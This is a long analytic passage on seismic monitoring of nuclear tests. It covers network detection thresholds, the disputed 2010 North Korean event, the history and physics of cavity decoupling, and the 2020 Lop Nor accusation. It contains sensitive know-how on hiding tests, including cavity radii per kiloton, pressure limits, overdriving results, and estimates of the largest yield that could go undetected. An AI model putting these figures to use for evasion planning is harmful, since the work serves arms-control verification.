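While North Korea was testing, seismologists revised their estimates of the smallest explosion the network could detect. The National Research Council's estimate of mb 3.4 for Asia comes from a map for late 2007, which gives the same figure for Europe, North Africa and North America and 3.8 for the whole world. In hard rock, an mb 3.4 explosion has a yield of about 90 tons in regions like North Korea and about 220 tons in regions like Iran.

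The 2007 map covered only the 38 primary stations then sending data, while the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 range of mb 3.0 to 3.5, or lower, assumed all 50. Adding the 12 missing stations would lower the map's figure for Asia from 3.4 to 3.2 or 3.3, in the middle of the 2002 range. The 2002 forecast therefore held up well, even though it was calculated for a network that barely existed and the later map drew on years of operating experience.

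The 2007 map is not exact either. *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations*, the NORSAR paper that published it, made no allowance for stations that record some regions much better than others.

A German study, Gaebler and Ceranna's *Detection capability of the IMS seismic network in 2013*, gave a higher worldwide figure of about mb 4.0 for the primary stations, or roughly 1 kt in Nevada's geology. They took the noise recorded at each station that year and calculated the P wave amplitude needed to reach three times that noise. For arrays, they first divided the noise by the square root of the number of sensors. They then converted the amplitude to a magnitude, using simulated curves to account for distance, and required detection at three stations.

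This is at least 0.2 units above the Council's worldwide figure, a signal 1.6 times as strong, even though the network had more stations by 2013. The method explains most of the gap:

- It uses only frequencies between 0.8 and 2.2 Hz, although nearby stations often record small explosions best at higher frequencies.
- Its magnitudes disagree with those in the data centre's bulletin at some distances, including those below about 2,200 km, where regional waves matter most.
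- Its basic version ignores waves that have passed through the Earth's core. Including them lowers the threshold considerably, especially in the southern hemisphere.

Gaebler and Ceranna call the method conservative after comparing it with events in the bulletin. The worldwide figure also doesn't show the large difference between the hemispheres, which exists because most stations are in the north. It is of little use for judging detection in Korea, since 14 primary stations had detected the mb 4.1 test there in 2006.

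The table sets these estimates side by side. The last row covers methods that also use stations outside the treaty's network.

| Estimate | Area | Stations | Threshold (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Europe, Asia, North America, North Africa | All 50 primary | 3.0–3.5 or lower |
| National Research Council, late 2007 | The same | 38 primary | 3.4 |
| National Research Council, late 2007 | Whole world | 38 primary | 3.8 |
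| Gaebler and Ceranna, 2013 noise | Whole world | Primary | About 4.0 |
| National Research Council, regional monitoring | Countries of concern to the United States | Any within 1,600 km | 2.8 |

The lowest and highest figures, 2.8 and 4.0, differ by 1.2 magnitude units, a factor of 16 in amplitude, mostly because they are estimates of different things. Quoting 4.0 as the size of test that North Korea could hide, or 2.8 as what the treaty network guarantees everywhere, means using the wrong row of the table.

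### The disputed event of 12 May 2010

A claim that North Korea secretly tested a very small device in 2010 would, if true, add a seventh test to the record. The first evidence came from Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish nuclear physicist who had worked for the CTBTO. His 2012 paper, *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, reported that four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had detected radioactive xenon or its decay products between 13 and 23 May. The air had passed over North Korea a few days earlier.

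De Geer restated the argument in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), a set of articles on the website 38 North. A treaty station on Okinawa had collected barium-140 and lanthanum-140, and laboratories later found traces of cerium-141 in its filters. These isotopes form from the decay of xenon-140 and xenon-141, gases with half-lives of only 13.6 and 1.7 seconds. The xenon must have escaped from the nuclear fuel within seconds to leave so much barium and so little else, and De Geer argues that only an explosion can release it that fast. The filters held none of the iodine that usually dominates a reactor leak, so something had blocked everything but the gases, as the rock around an underground explosion would.

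The two gases also decay at different rates, so the ratio of their decay products shows how long after the explosion the gas escaped. After ten seconds, 60% of the xenon-140 remains but less than 2% of the xenon-141. De Geer calculated a little under ten seconds. The ratio of barium to lanthanum, which changes more slowly, put the explosion between the morning of 10 May and the afternoon of 12 May.

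The longer-lived xenon isotopes detected at a South Korean station were in the wrong proportions for a single explosion in May, so De Geer first proposed two tests a month apart in the same chamber. North Korea had announced on 12 May that it had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, which seemed to support this. De Geer later dropped the idea of a second test, because a single test could also explain the proportions if cooling rock had trapped some of the elements that decay into xenon. He called the two-test idea his biggest mistake in terms of credibility. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, wrote in the same 38 North debate that a test was a reasonable hypothesis but that he did not believe one had happened, mainly because of the methods.

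Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, then looked for the explosion in five days of records from MDJ, the sensitive station in north-east China. They slid the seismogram of a known North Korean test along the new record and measured how well the two matched. This method can reveal signals too weak to see, but only from a source close to the known test. As a check, they used the 2006 seismogram to find the 2009 test, which scored 9.8. On the five days in 2010, the highest score was about 7.0, and the best matches for the two known tests fell hours apart, as expected from random noise.

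Schaff and colleagues concluded that no coupled explosion above about a ton had taken place near the site on those days. De Geer had assumed that a coupled explosion of up to 50 tons could go unnoticed. They replied that he had confused a network's detection threshold with the monitoring threshold, which is much lower because analysts know where and when to look and can use any station that was running.

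Their search stopped at midnight on 11 May 2010, and a seismic event followed at 00:08:45 on 12 May. Zhang and Wen found it in 2015 in records from Chinese stations 80 to 200 km from the site. Other researchers did not have access to these records. Zhang and Wen gave the event a magnitude of 1.44, placed it within a kilometre of the known tests, and concluded that it was a nuclear explosion of 2.9 ± 0.8 tons. To estimate the error in the location, Zhang and Wen, in *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test*, scaled the signals of the 2013 test down to about 1/15,000 of their size and added noise from May 2010.

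Other researchers confirmed that the event occurred, but not that it was an explosion. Kim and colleagues, including the three researchers who ran the 2012 search, used records from a temporary network in north-east China to locate it 4 to 10 km south-west of the 2009 test. That distance would explain why its signals at MDJ and the treaty stations had not matched those of the earlier explosions, since the matching method fails when events are more than a couple of kilometres apart.

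To identify the event of 12 May 2010, they compared P and S waves, using 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions that MDJ had recorded. At frequencies of 6 to 9 Hz, the P wave was on average about three times as strong as the S wave for explosions, but only 0.6 times as strong for earthquakes. A formula based on these ratios sorted all 24 events correctly, with an estimated error rate of 0.6%. It also classed North Korea's first two tests as explosions and the 2010 event as an earthquake. Ratios from the station that Zhang and Wen had used gave the same result for the 2010 event.

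Kim and colleagues also objected to the narrow margin of error on the yield. They estimated that a coupled explosion of this magnitude would have a yield of around one ton, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five.

Their method had a weak point because waves from another event had obscured the record at MDJ, so they had to apply a formula derived from one station to records from others. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) addresses this problem. Using the same temporary network, it places the event within 2 km of the 2009 test and classes it as a small explosion. It also finds that the difference between earthquakes and explosions varies with magnitude, noise and station, so analysts should judge each station separately.

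The timing favours a test. Zhang and Wen's search covered about two months, and a single natural event at a random moment in that period would have about a 4% chance of falling in De Geer's 54-hour window. The P and S waves favour an earthquake, but the 0.6% error rate is probably too optimistic for a formula based on 24 events at a different station. The particles are good evidence of some kind of explosive release in the region, but much weaker evidence that it happened at this site, because locating the source depends on weather models.

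The sizes are also hard to reconcile. The estimated gas leaks correspond to a fission yield of 1 to 20 tons, while De Geer suspects a total yield of around 100 tons. A coupled explosion of that size would have been obvious at MDJ, so the claim requires that North Korea muffled the explosion. The question remains open, and inspecting the site would be the most direct way to settle it.

Neither answer would be evidence against the published thresholds, because at magnitude 1.5 the event's signal was about 80 times weaker than the weakest one the network was expected to detect in Asia.

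### Six out of six

If the six announced tests were independent trials with the same chance p of detection, the chance of detecting all six would be p⁶. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.61, so with 95% confidence the detection rate is at least 61%. Showing a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 detections in a row. If the event of May 2010 was also a test, the seismic network detected six of seven, and the lower bound falls to about 48%.

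But the six detections are weak evidence for the published figure, because the last five tests were almost certain to be detected under any reasonable estimate of the threshold. If the true threshold in Korea had been mb 4.1, far worse than published, the network would still have had a 90% chance of detecting the first test and a nearly 100% chance of detecting each of the others. The chance of detecting all six would then have been nearly 90%, compared with close to 100% for a threshold of 3.4.

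All six explosions also took place at one site, in rock that transmits seismic waves well, and North Korea announced each of them. There is no evidence that it tried to muffle any of them. The record therefore contains no known nuclear explosion between mb 3.4 and 4.1, where explosions would really test the published threshold. A state trying to hide a device like the one tested in 2006 would have had to weaken its signal about fivefold to reach the 3.4 threshold, and about thirteenfold for a 90% chance of escaping detection.

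## Cavity decoupling: what was predicted and what was measured

Setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity can weaken its seismic signal by much more than a factor of 13. An American test in 1966 weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, but its yield was only 380 tons, and experts still disagree about how well the method would work for larger explosions or in rock other than salt. Physicists estimated the method's performance before anyone had tried it, as seismologists did for the treaty's network, and most of the physicists' estimates were too high.

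### Why a cavity weakens the signal

A nuclear device detonated while packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it and permanently pushes the rock farther out, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy heats the gas inside instead. If the gas pressure on the wall is low enough, the rock stays within its elastic limit, so it gives slightly and then springs back without cracking or flowing. Seismologists call this full decoupling. Some waves still escape because the wall moves a little.

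The weight of the overlying rock determines how much gas pressure the cavity wall can take, because it squeezes the surrounding rock, which is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched. The usual rule limits the gas pressure to half the pressure of the overlying rock. It is named after Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, who developed the decoupling theory. The rock pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every five metres of depth, so at 1 km it is about 200 atmospheres and the limit is about 100.

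Elastic theory then gives the strength of the signal. For a spherical cavity of radius R containing gas at pressure P, the rock at distance r from the centre moves outward by

u = P R³ / (4 μ r²)

where μ is the stiffness of the rock. The pressure is proportional to the energy per unit of volume, so P = k W / R³, where W is the yield and k depends on the gas. Putting this into the first formula cancels the R³ and leaves

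u = k W / (4 μ r²)

Once a cavity is large enough to keep the rock elastic, the movement depends on the yield but not on the size of the cavity. A larger cavity has a lower pressure but a larger wall, so the two effects cancel. Lloyd Berkner's panel on improving the Geneva system had reached this result by March 1959, according to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, which Berkner sent to President Eisenhower's science adviser.

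At a given depth the permitted pressure is fixed, so decoupling ten times the yield takes a cavity with ten times the volume, or 2.2 times the radius. The National Research Council gives a radius of about 25 metres for 1 kt in salt about 1 km down. The gas would press on about 8,000 square metres of wall at 100 to 150 atmospheres. Nearer the surface, the overlying rock weighs less, so the permitted pressure is lower and the same yield needs a larger cavity.

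A cavity weakens high-frequency waves much less than low-frequency ones. An explosion's waves are about equally strong up to its corner frequency and grow weaker above it. The larger the region of rock the explosion deforms, the lower its corner frequency. A coupled explosion deforms rock far beyond the device, while a decoupled one acts like a source about the size of its cavity. For a 10 kt explosion, the calculated corner frequency is 2 Hz if it is coupled and 12.5 Hz if it is fully decoupled. Between those frequencies, the coupled signal weakens with increasing frequency while the decoupled one does not, so the difference between them shrinks. Decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but about 15 at 10 Hz. For a 1 kt explosion, the factor drops to 30 at about 15 Hz and to 10 at about 25 Hz.

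This helps regional stations more than distant ones. Regional waves often carry frequencies up to 20 Hz in places where the crust transmits them well, including North Korea, most of Russia and the area around China's test site. A decoupled explosion would look less muffled at a station there than at one abroad. But the curves behind these figures come from computer models, and models of decoupling have a poor record.

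### The estimates of 1959 and the Cowboy shots

Berkner's panel examined decoupling on 5 and 6 March 1959. It compared the calculated movement of a cavity wall in hard rock with the movement in the Rainier test, where the ground 110 metres from the device had shifted by 15 cm. It concluded that the decoupled signal would be about 700 times weaker. Since the Geneva network was supposed to identify explosions of 5 kt, the panel calculated that a tester could in theory conceal 3.5 megatons, though the size and cost of the hole would make this very difficult.

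In its conclusions, the panel claimed only "a factor of ten or more" rather than this figure. It listed several gaps in the theory. Nobody knew how many cracks the rock would contain, and cracks could let the wall move much further. The theory also predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than instruments had recorded from explosions of the same yield in the open air, which the panel called a paradox. The panel recommended a series of chemical explosions leading up to full-scale nuclear ones.

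Latter and three RAND colleagues published a lower figure the same month. They estimated that a cavity in salt or hard rock would weaken the signal by a factor of 300 compared with a coupled explosion in tuff, such as Rainier. The cavity would need a volume of 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, or a sphere about 25.6 metres in radius for 1 kt. This size estimate has held up almost exactly. Construction engineers told Latter that they could build cavities for 100 kt, and he expected the Geneva network to miss an explosion of that size in one.

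The chemical tests, called Cowboy, followed within a year. American scientists set off charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds (9 to 900 kg) in two spherical cavities about 240 metres down in salt, one 3.7 and the other 9.1 metres across. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, reported that a charge in a large enough cavity made a signal about 120 times weaker than the same charge packed in salt. He considered this consistent with the estimate of 300, because that estimate compared a cavity in salt with a coupled explosion in tuff. The two figures would agree if coupled explosions made signals two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff.

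Gnome, the 1961 nuclear test in salt, cast doubt on this explanation because it made a much stronger signal than scientists had expected from the chemical shots. Gnome's waves passed through different regions on their way to the stations, so one shot is not enough to determine how the two rocks compare. But it removed most of the reason for multiplying Cowboy's 120 by 2.5.

Latter was more surprised by the results of overdriving, which means firing a charge too large for its cavity. He had thought that decoupling might fail completely once the rock passed its elastic limit. Instead, a 1,000-pound charge in the smaller cavity, about 15 times too large by his rule, still made a signal 30 times weaker than a coupled one. With twice the charge, the signal was about 15 times weaker. Latter concluded that a tester could fire 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt without the Geneva network detecting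 it, and added that cavities of that size already existed.

Cowboy's charges were chemical, and the largest weighed less than a ton. Latter thought a nuclear explosion would, if anything, decouple better. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, calculated that overdriven cavities about 1 km deep in a medium like salt would have a decoupling factor at least as high as Cowboy's and perhaps much higher. A large nuclear explosion first tested this sixteen years later.

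### Sterling and Azgir

In 1964 the United States exploded Salmon, a coupled 5.3 kt device, in a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a cavity 16.7 metres in radius, and in 1966 the United States fired a 0.38 kt device called Sterling inside it. Calculations made just before the shot gave a decoupling factor of about 125. The measured factor was 72 ± 8. The signal was 1.7 times as strong as predicted, a difference of about a quarter of a magnitude unit.

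This remains the only nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled. Its pressure was 1.8 times Latter's limit, and the rock deformed permanently as far as 80 metres from the device. But Denny and Goodman re-examined the records in 1990 and concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70. Many later discussions of evasion used 70 for explosions of any size, including in the claim that a 70 kt test could pass for 1 kt. The National Research Council rejects that claim because nobody could fully decouple 70 kt, and because the treaty's network would detect the remaining 1 kt signal with high confidence anyway.

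The evidence for larger yields comes from a Soviet test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 a 64 kt explosion about 1 km down in a salt dome left a cavity with a mean diameter of 74 metres. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded a device of 8 to 10 kt inside it. The cavity could have fully decoupled about 3 kt, according to both Latter's rule and the National Academy of Sciences' later estimate, so the device was about three times too large for full decoupling.

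The two explosions took place at the same depth in the same salt. The first had a magnitude of 6.06 and the second 4.06, so the first signal was 100 times as strong, but its yield was only 6.4 to 8 times as large. At a fixed depth the signal grows in proportion to the yield, so the cavity must account for the remaining factor of 12.5 to 15.6. The seismologist Lynn Sykes published a figure of 12 to 15 in 1996, using stations 785 to 2,760 km away.

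Computer calculations from 1994 and 2009, adjusted to match Sterling's factor of 72, put the Azgir factor at 50 to 65, roughly four times too high. With a factor that large, the explosion would have measured about mb 3.4 to 3.5, close to the threshold that the treaty's network later reached in Asia. Its measured magnitude was instead about the same as that of North Korea's 2006 test. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it, and news reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test. Measurements made 2 to 110 km from the explosion are much less certain, but they also give factors well below the calculated ones.

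The Azgir result also contradicted Latter's 1960 forecast. Cowboy's cavity weakened the signal 30-fold even with a charge 15 times too large for full decoupling, while the Azgir cavity weakened it at most 15-fold with a device only three times too large. Together, the Azgir and Sterling results suggest that the decoupling factor in salt falls steeply once the gas pressure reaches one to two times the pressure of the overlying rock.

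The National Research Council's Seismology Subcommittee reviewed these data in its 2012 report and blamed the codes' description of the salt. Modellers took the salt's strength from laboratory samples, or from salt that no earlier explosion had shocked. The wall of a real cavity has been through a nuclear explosion or years of mining, and it behaves differently. Two of the modellers, Goldstein and Glen, had already noted in the subtitle of a 1993 paper that prediction is harder than simulation.

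### Soft rock and hard rock

Most countries that might want to test in secret would have to do so in rock other than salt. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and there is no thick salt at Russia's Novaya Zemlya site, China's Lop Nor, or the Indian and Pakistani test sites.

In 1985 the United States set off a small decoupled nuclear explosion, Mill Yard, in a hemispherical cavity 11 metres in radius in soft rock in Nevada. Analysts have never agreed on how much the cavity weakened the signal. Fully decoupling 1 kt in that rock would take a sphere about 40 metres in radius, with 96 times the volume of Mill Yard's cavity, so the test is weak evidence about explosions large enough to matter. Two other American explosions in cavities of the same size had somewhat higher yields, and the cavities probably reduced their signals by only small factors.

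Nobody is known to have fired a nuclear device in a cavity in hard rock. Chemical explosions in such cavities, from a few pounds to about 10 tons, have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40. It is uncertain how these factors translate to nuclear explosions, because a nuclear device releases its energy from a much smaller mass. Hard rock also contains joints and faults of every size, which the usual codes leave out by treating the rock as continuous. Since those codes were wrong about salt, which is far more uniform, the subcommittee expects them to do worse in hard rock. One accidental result comes from the Degelen Mountain area of Semipalatinsk, where an explosion close to the site of an earlier one reportedly made a signal about ten times weaker than expected.

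| Explosions | Rock | Estimated decoupling factor | Measured decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959, chemical, up to 0.9 tons | Salt | 300, compared with tuff | 120, compared with salt |
| Sterling, 1966, 0.38 kt | Salt | 125 | 72 |
| Azgir, 1976, 8–10 kt, overdriven | Salt | 50–65, calculated afterwards | 12–15 |
| Mill Yard, 1985 | Soft rock | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Chemical shots, up to about 10 tons | Hard rock | 300, compared with tuff | 20–40 |

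The physicists who proposed decoupling overestimated how well a cavity would hide an explosion, and in the same years American scientists underestimated how well the Geneva network could detect explosions. The claim that a tester could hide 20 or 100 kt depended on both errors.

### From 7 kilotons to half a kiloton

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences panel estimated how large a test a state could hide. It began with the network's detection threshold of about 100 tons for a coupled explosion in hard rock. Multiplying this by Sterling's decoupling factor of 70 gives 7 kt. The panel called 7 kt an upper bound but did not think it plausible, and concluded that a tester could not reliably hide anything larger than 1 or 2 kt.

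Part of the reduction follows from the arithmetic of thresholds. A tester who wanted a 90% chance of escaping would have to stay well below the network's 90% threshold, which brings 7 kt down to about 3 kt before any practical difficulty comes in. The rest of the reduction is a judgement about whether the whole scheme could work, and the panel's reasons for it have little to do with seismology:

- The gas would press on thousands of square metres of wall, any crack in which could let radioactive xenon escape. Methods that engineers developed for keeping gas in after coupled explosions do not carry over, because a decoupled explosion does not melt the rock around it.
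- A cavity does not reduce the amount of radioactive material. A decoupled explosion of 1 to 5 kt could release as much gas as a coupled one of the same yield.
- The tester would have to control the yield. A device that turned out more powerful than planned would overdrive its cavity, as at Azgir.
- Developing a weapon would often take several tests, and everyone involved in building the cavity would have to keep the secret.

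The panel acknowledged that specialists had answers to some of these points, but it asked whether anyone could make all of them work at once. It dismissed claims that a state could hide explosions of 20 or 50 kt. Even with a decoupling factor of 70, these would produce signals like those of coupled explosions of about 290 and 710 tons, or magnitudes 3.9 and 4.3 in hard rock.

The American government's own standard was similar. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Fred Eimer as saying in 1999 that a presidential directive called for verification to identify evasive tests of "about a few kilotons yield" with high confidence across broad areas of the world. The main committee of the National Research Council repeated the 1 to 2 kt finding in 2012 and found no new technical developments that would make evasion easier.

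The Seismology Subcommittee set a lower figure for hard rock, taking 40 as the highest decoupling factor that monitors should assume. It thought a tester trying to avoid detection would count on a factor of only 10 to 20 and would not try more than about half a kiloton. With a factor of 20, a 500-ton explosion produces the same seismic signal as a fully coupled 25-ton explosion, or a magnitude of about 2.8 in hard rock. That matches the Council's threshold for regional monitoring of countries that concern the United States, but it is about 0.6 magnitude units below the treaty network's threshold for Asia. The half-kiloton figure therefore assumes that someone is monitoring from nearby stations.

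The subcommittee wrote that stations would probably detect a decoupled test of 1 to 10 kt in a country of concern. Applying a decoupling factor of 70 to the Azgir records gives a magnitude of 2.4 for a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion in the salt there and 3.4 for a 10 kt one. The treaty network's threshold for Asia is about 3.4, so the 10 kt explosion is at the threshold and the 1 kt explosion is one unit below it. For 1 kt, the subcommittee relies on places where the network can detect much smaller events than its threshold map indicates, such as Novaya Zemlya, where the treaty's stations can detect a coupled explosion of 15 tons.

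### The case for taking decoupling more seriously

Several specialists considered decoupling more practical than the two reviews did. They accepted that it is impractical above about 10 kt, and the disagreement was over yields from about 1 to 10 kt.

Lawrence Turnbull proposed that testers could use large cavities for yields well above 1 kt. He also said that the Soviet Union had already tested evasively in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The subcommittee replied that stations had recorded both explosions. The 2.1 kt Kola explosion measured magnitude 4.6 at 47 stations, so nothing had muffled it. The Ukrainian explosion, of about 0.3 kt, measured 3.3 at a Norwegian array, about as expected for a small explosion in the soft rock of a coal mine.

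The reply about Ukraine is weaker than it sounds because seismologists already knew when to look, as with the Alaskan record of Rainier. *The New York Times* reported the explosion in 1992, with its date and time, and seismologists published the Norwegian signal the following year. The subcommittee adds that an advanced array running in northern Europe by 1993 would have recorded the event much better.

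In *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (2001), William Leith of the US Geological Survey pointed to the very large cavities that industry has made in salt, mainly to store oil and gas, and to the widespread salt deposits in China and Iran. He thought that spherical cavities in hard rock for tests above 1 kt would be expensive and require technology that few countries have.

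The subcommittee used Leith's own figures to argue against the method. He had assumed that 1 kt in hard rock needed a cavity radius of 20 metres. The seismologist J. R. Murphy, who generally took decoupling more seriously, concluded in 2009 that the radius was almost the same as in salt, about 25 metres. The larger radius doubles the volume, so the difficulties Leith described begin at about 0.5 kt instead of 1 kt. Nearly all industrial salt cavities contain liquid or pressurised gas, and an explosion in a brine-filled cavity would be well coupled. Operators seldom replace the contents with air because the cavity may collapse. In the 1980s the Soviet Union made fifteen cavities near Astrakhan with nuclear explosions of about 3 to 15 kt, intending to store gas products in them. Most, and perhaps all, had closed up within several years, as Leith told Sykes in 2001.

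There are also few cavities from old nuclear explosions. A coupled explosion in salt leaves a cavity that can fully decouple a later explosion of only a twentieth to a fourteenth of the original yield. Only eight Soviet cavities could fully decouple 1 kt or more, with a maximum of 4.2 kt, and all eight are now in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. Their locations are public, and earthquakes are so rare there that any seismic event would immediately look suspicious.

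J. L. Stevens and colleagues argued in 1991 that overdriven cavities in salt could still have very large decoupling factors, which would let a tester use a much smaller cavity. The subcommittee answered this claim with the Azgir and Cowboy data, and Murphy acknowledged that his model did not fit the overdriven cases. Stevens's group and others also proposed long or flattened cavities, which are easier to build than spheres of the same volume. Small chemical explosions in these shapes have given roughly the same decoupling factors as in spheres. Long cavities have more wall for the same volume, so they are more likely to meet a crack. Part of the wall is also closer to the device, where the first shock is strongest and may push the rock past its elastic limit.

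The sceptics have the better case on overdriving, because Azgir is a direct measurement at the yields in dispute. They have less evidence about full decoupling above 0.4 kt, which nobody has tried. Azgir tested a cavity that was too small for the yield, so it does not rule out a decoupling factor of 70 for 3 kt in the same cavity. The claim that no state could secretly build a large enough cavity depends on engineering and government secrecy, which neither review could measure. But a tester would face the same gaps in the evidence. The published record contains one decoupled nuclear explosion that worked roughly as planned, another whose signal was four times stronger than codes later calculated, and none in the rock that most testers would have to use.

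### Mine blasts as cover

Hiding a test behind a mine blast runs into similar limits. Because mining companies fire their charges in sequence, their blasts make signals 30 to 100 times weaker than a single charge of the same total size. In the treaty data centre's bulletins for 2007 and 2008, the subcommittee found only six mining regions that routinely produced events above magnitude 3.5, including coalfields in Wyoming, Siberia and eastern Australia. The largest events were around magnitude 3.9, equivalent to a coupled nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons. Under the rule that a hidden explosion can be at most a tenth the size of its cover, the limit would be 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere the subcommittee allows up to a few hundred tons, apparently because it takes a tenth of the total weight of explosive, which runs to kilotons in the biggest blasts. The largest charges are also fired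 at surface mines, while a nuclear test has to be deep underground. These mines produce so many signals that analysts know their usual pattern well and can compare a new event with years of earlier ones.

### The Nevada explosion of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel at its Nevada site. NNSA (2026) said that day that the experiment was meant especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind of test that the United States says China conducted in June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Researchers measured ground motion, sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas, and NNSA plans to use the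 data to check its models and detection algorithms. The announcement did not include the size of the charge or any results.

The explosion closely matches one in a series that American laboratories had already described. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, set out three explosions in P Tunnel with identical charges of 13,580 kg:

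| Shot | Planned or actual date | Chamber | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 October 2023 | About 2.2 m radius, filled with sand | Full |
| B | 2026 | Hemisphere, 11 m radius, 2,788 cubic metres | Decoupled |
| DL | 2027 | Hemisphere, 3.8 m radius, 134 cubic metres | Partly decoupled |

NNSA did not name the September shot, but the tunnel, the year and the emphasis on decoupling suggest it was shot B. *Explosive evidence*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory article by Arena (2025), also listed one explosion for 2026 and one for 2027. Shot A, the comparison, was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. Myers and colleagues report that stations at least 300 km away recorded it.

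Analysts of the older tests had to correct for yield before they could calculate a decoupling factor, because Salmon was 14 times as large as Sterling and the first Azgir explosion was several times as large as the second. This design uses equal charges in nearby parts of the same tunnel, so analysts can divide one signal by the other at each frequency, which will also show how quickly the factor falls at high frequencies. One stated aim of the series is to test whether existing models predict the difference between coupled and decoupled explosions.

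Shot B's planned chamber has the same shape and radius as Mill Yard's. By the Council's estimate for that kind of rock, it would fully decouple about 10 tons, so 16 tons would exceed the limit by roughly as much as Sterling exceeded Latter's. The plan also called for a tracer, xenon-133, the gas that reached Yellowknife after North Korea's first test. Measuring how much of it escapes through the rock would help with the argument about leaks, because there is almost no data on them from decoupled nuclear explosions.

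The results will apply most directly to small explosions in tuff. Sixteen tons is about a sixtieth of a kiloton, and how chemical results carry over to nuclear explosions remains uncertain, as it was for Cowboy. The 2027 shot, which will put the same charge into a chamber with about a twentieth of the volume, may add more to the old dispute about overdriving. If tuff behaves as salt did in the Cowboy cavities, the decoupling factor should fall to about a quarter of shot B's, and if it behaves as salt did at Azgir, the factor should fall much further.

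## The event of 22 June 2020 near China's Lop Nor test site

On 6 February 2026, nearly eight months before the Nevada explosion, the United States accused China of hiding a nuclear test in a cavity. If the accusation is true, the test would be the first confirmed attempt to hide a nuclear explosion from the treaty's network. The public evidence is a weak seismic signal whose cause seismologists outside the American government have not been able to determine.

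### The accusation and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said that China was preparing tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

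The United States already suspected China of secret testing before 22 June 2020. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had probably carried out several weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, quotes the department's next report, which was published in June 2020 but drafted before the 22nd. It listed extensive excavation at Lop Nor, the use of explosive containment chambers, and China's frequent blocking of data from its own stations in the treaty's network. Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's post in President Trump's first term, finds the accusation highly credible because officials evidently have unpublished intelligence. He has also argued for years that the United States should conduct small yield-producing tests of its own, which the accusation would help to justify.

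On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, 720 km away (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). ThePrint identifies the station as PS23. This primary station, at Makanchi, had also recorded North Korea's 2006 test from five times that distance. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw declined to estimate its true yield or to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic readings.

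*China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ambassador Li Song called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. But a motive for the accusation is not evidence that it is false, and China has not published any data of its own.

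### What the treaty's network recorded

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech that on 22 June 2020 its monitoring network had found no event resembling a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding (Floyd, 2026). In a second statement on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 GMT on 22 June. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT equivalent at which the network can identify explosions, so these data alone could not establish their cause.

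Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events in his first statement. His two statements do not contradict each other, because in the first he was responding to reports of a test in the hundreds of tons, and the network had found nothing that looked like one. But the first statement gave the impression that the stations had recorded nothing at all. Li Song used it on 11 February as full proof that the accusation was groundless. It could not prove that, because the network might have missed a small or muffled test, and the second statement weakened his argument further.

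The two events do not appear in the data centre's reviewed bulletin. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) found only one event there for the surrounding region from 21 to 23 June, with a magnitude of 3.87, at 10:38 GMT on 22 June, more than an hour after the disputed signal. The two events' absence is expected from the published thresholds. A magnitude 2.75 event is 0.65 units below the National Research Council's threshold of 3.4 for Asia, so its signal is about 4.5 times too weak for reliable detection at three stations. One sensitive station still recorded it, as the South Korean array would have recorded a very small North Korean test.

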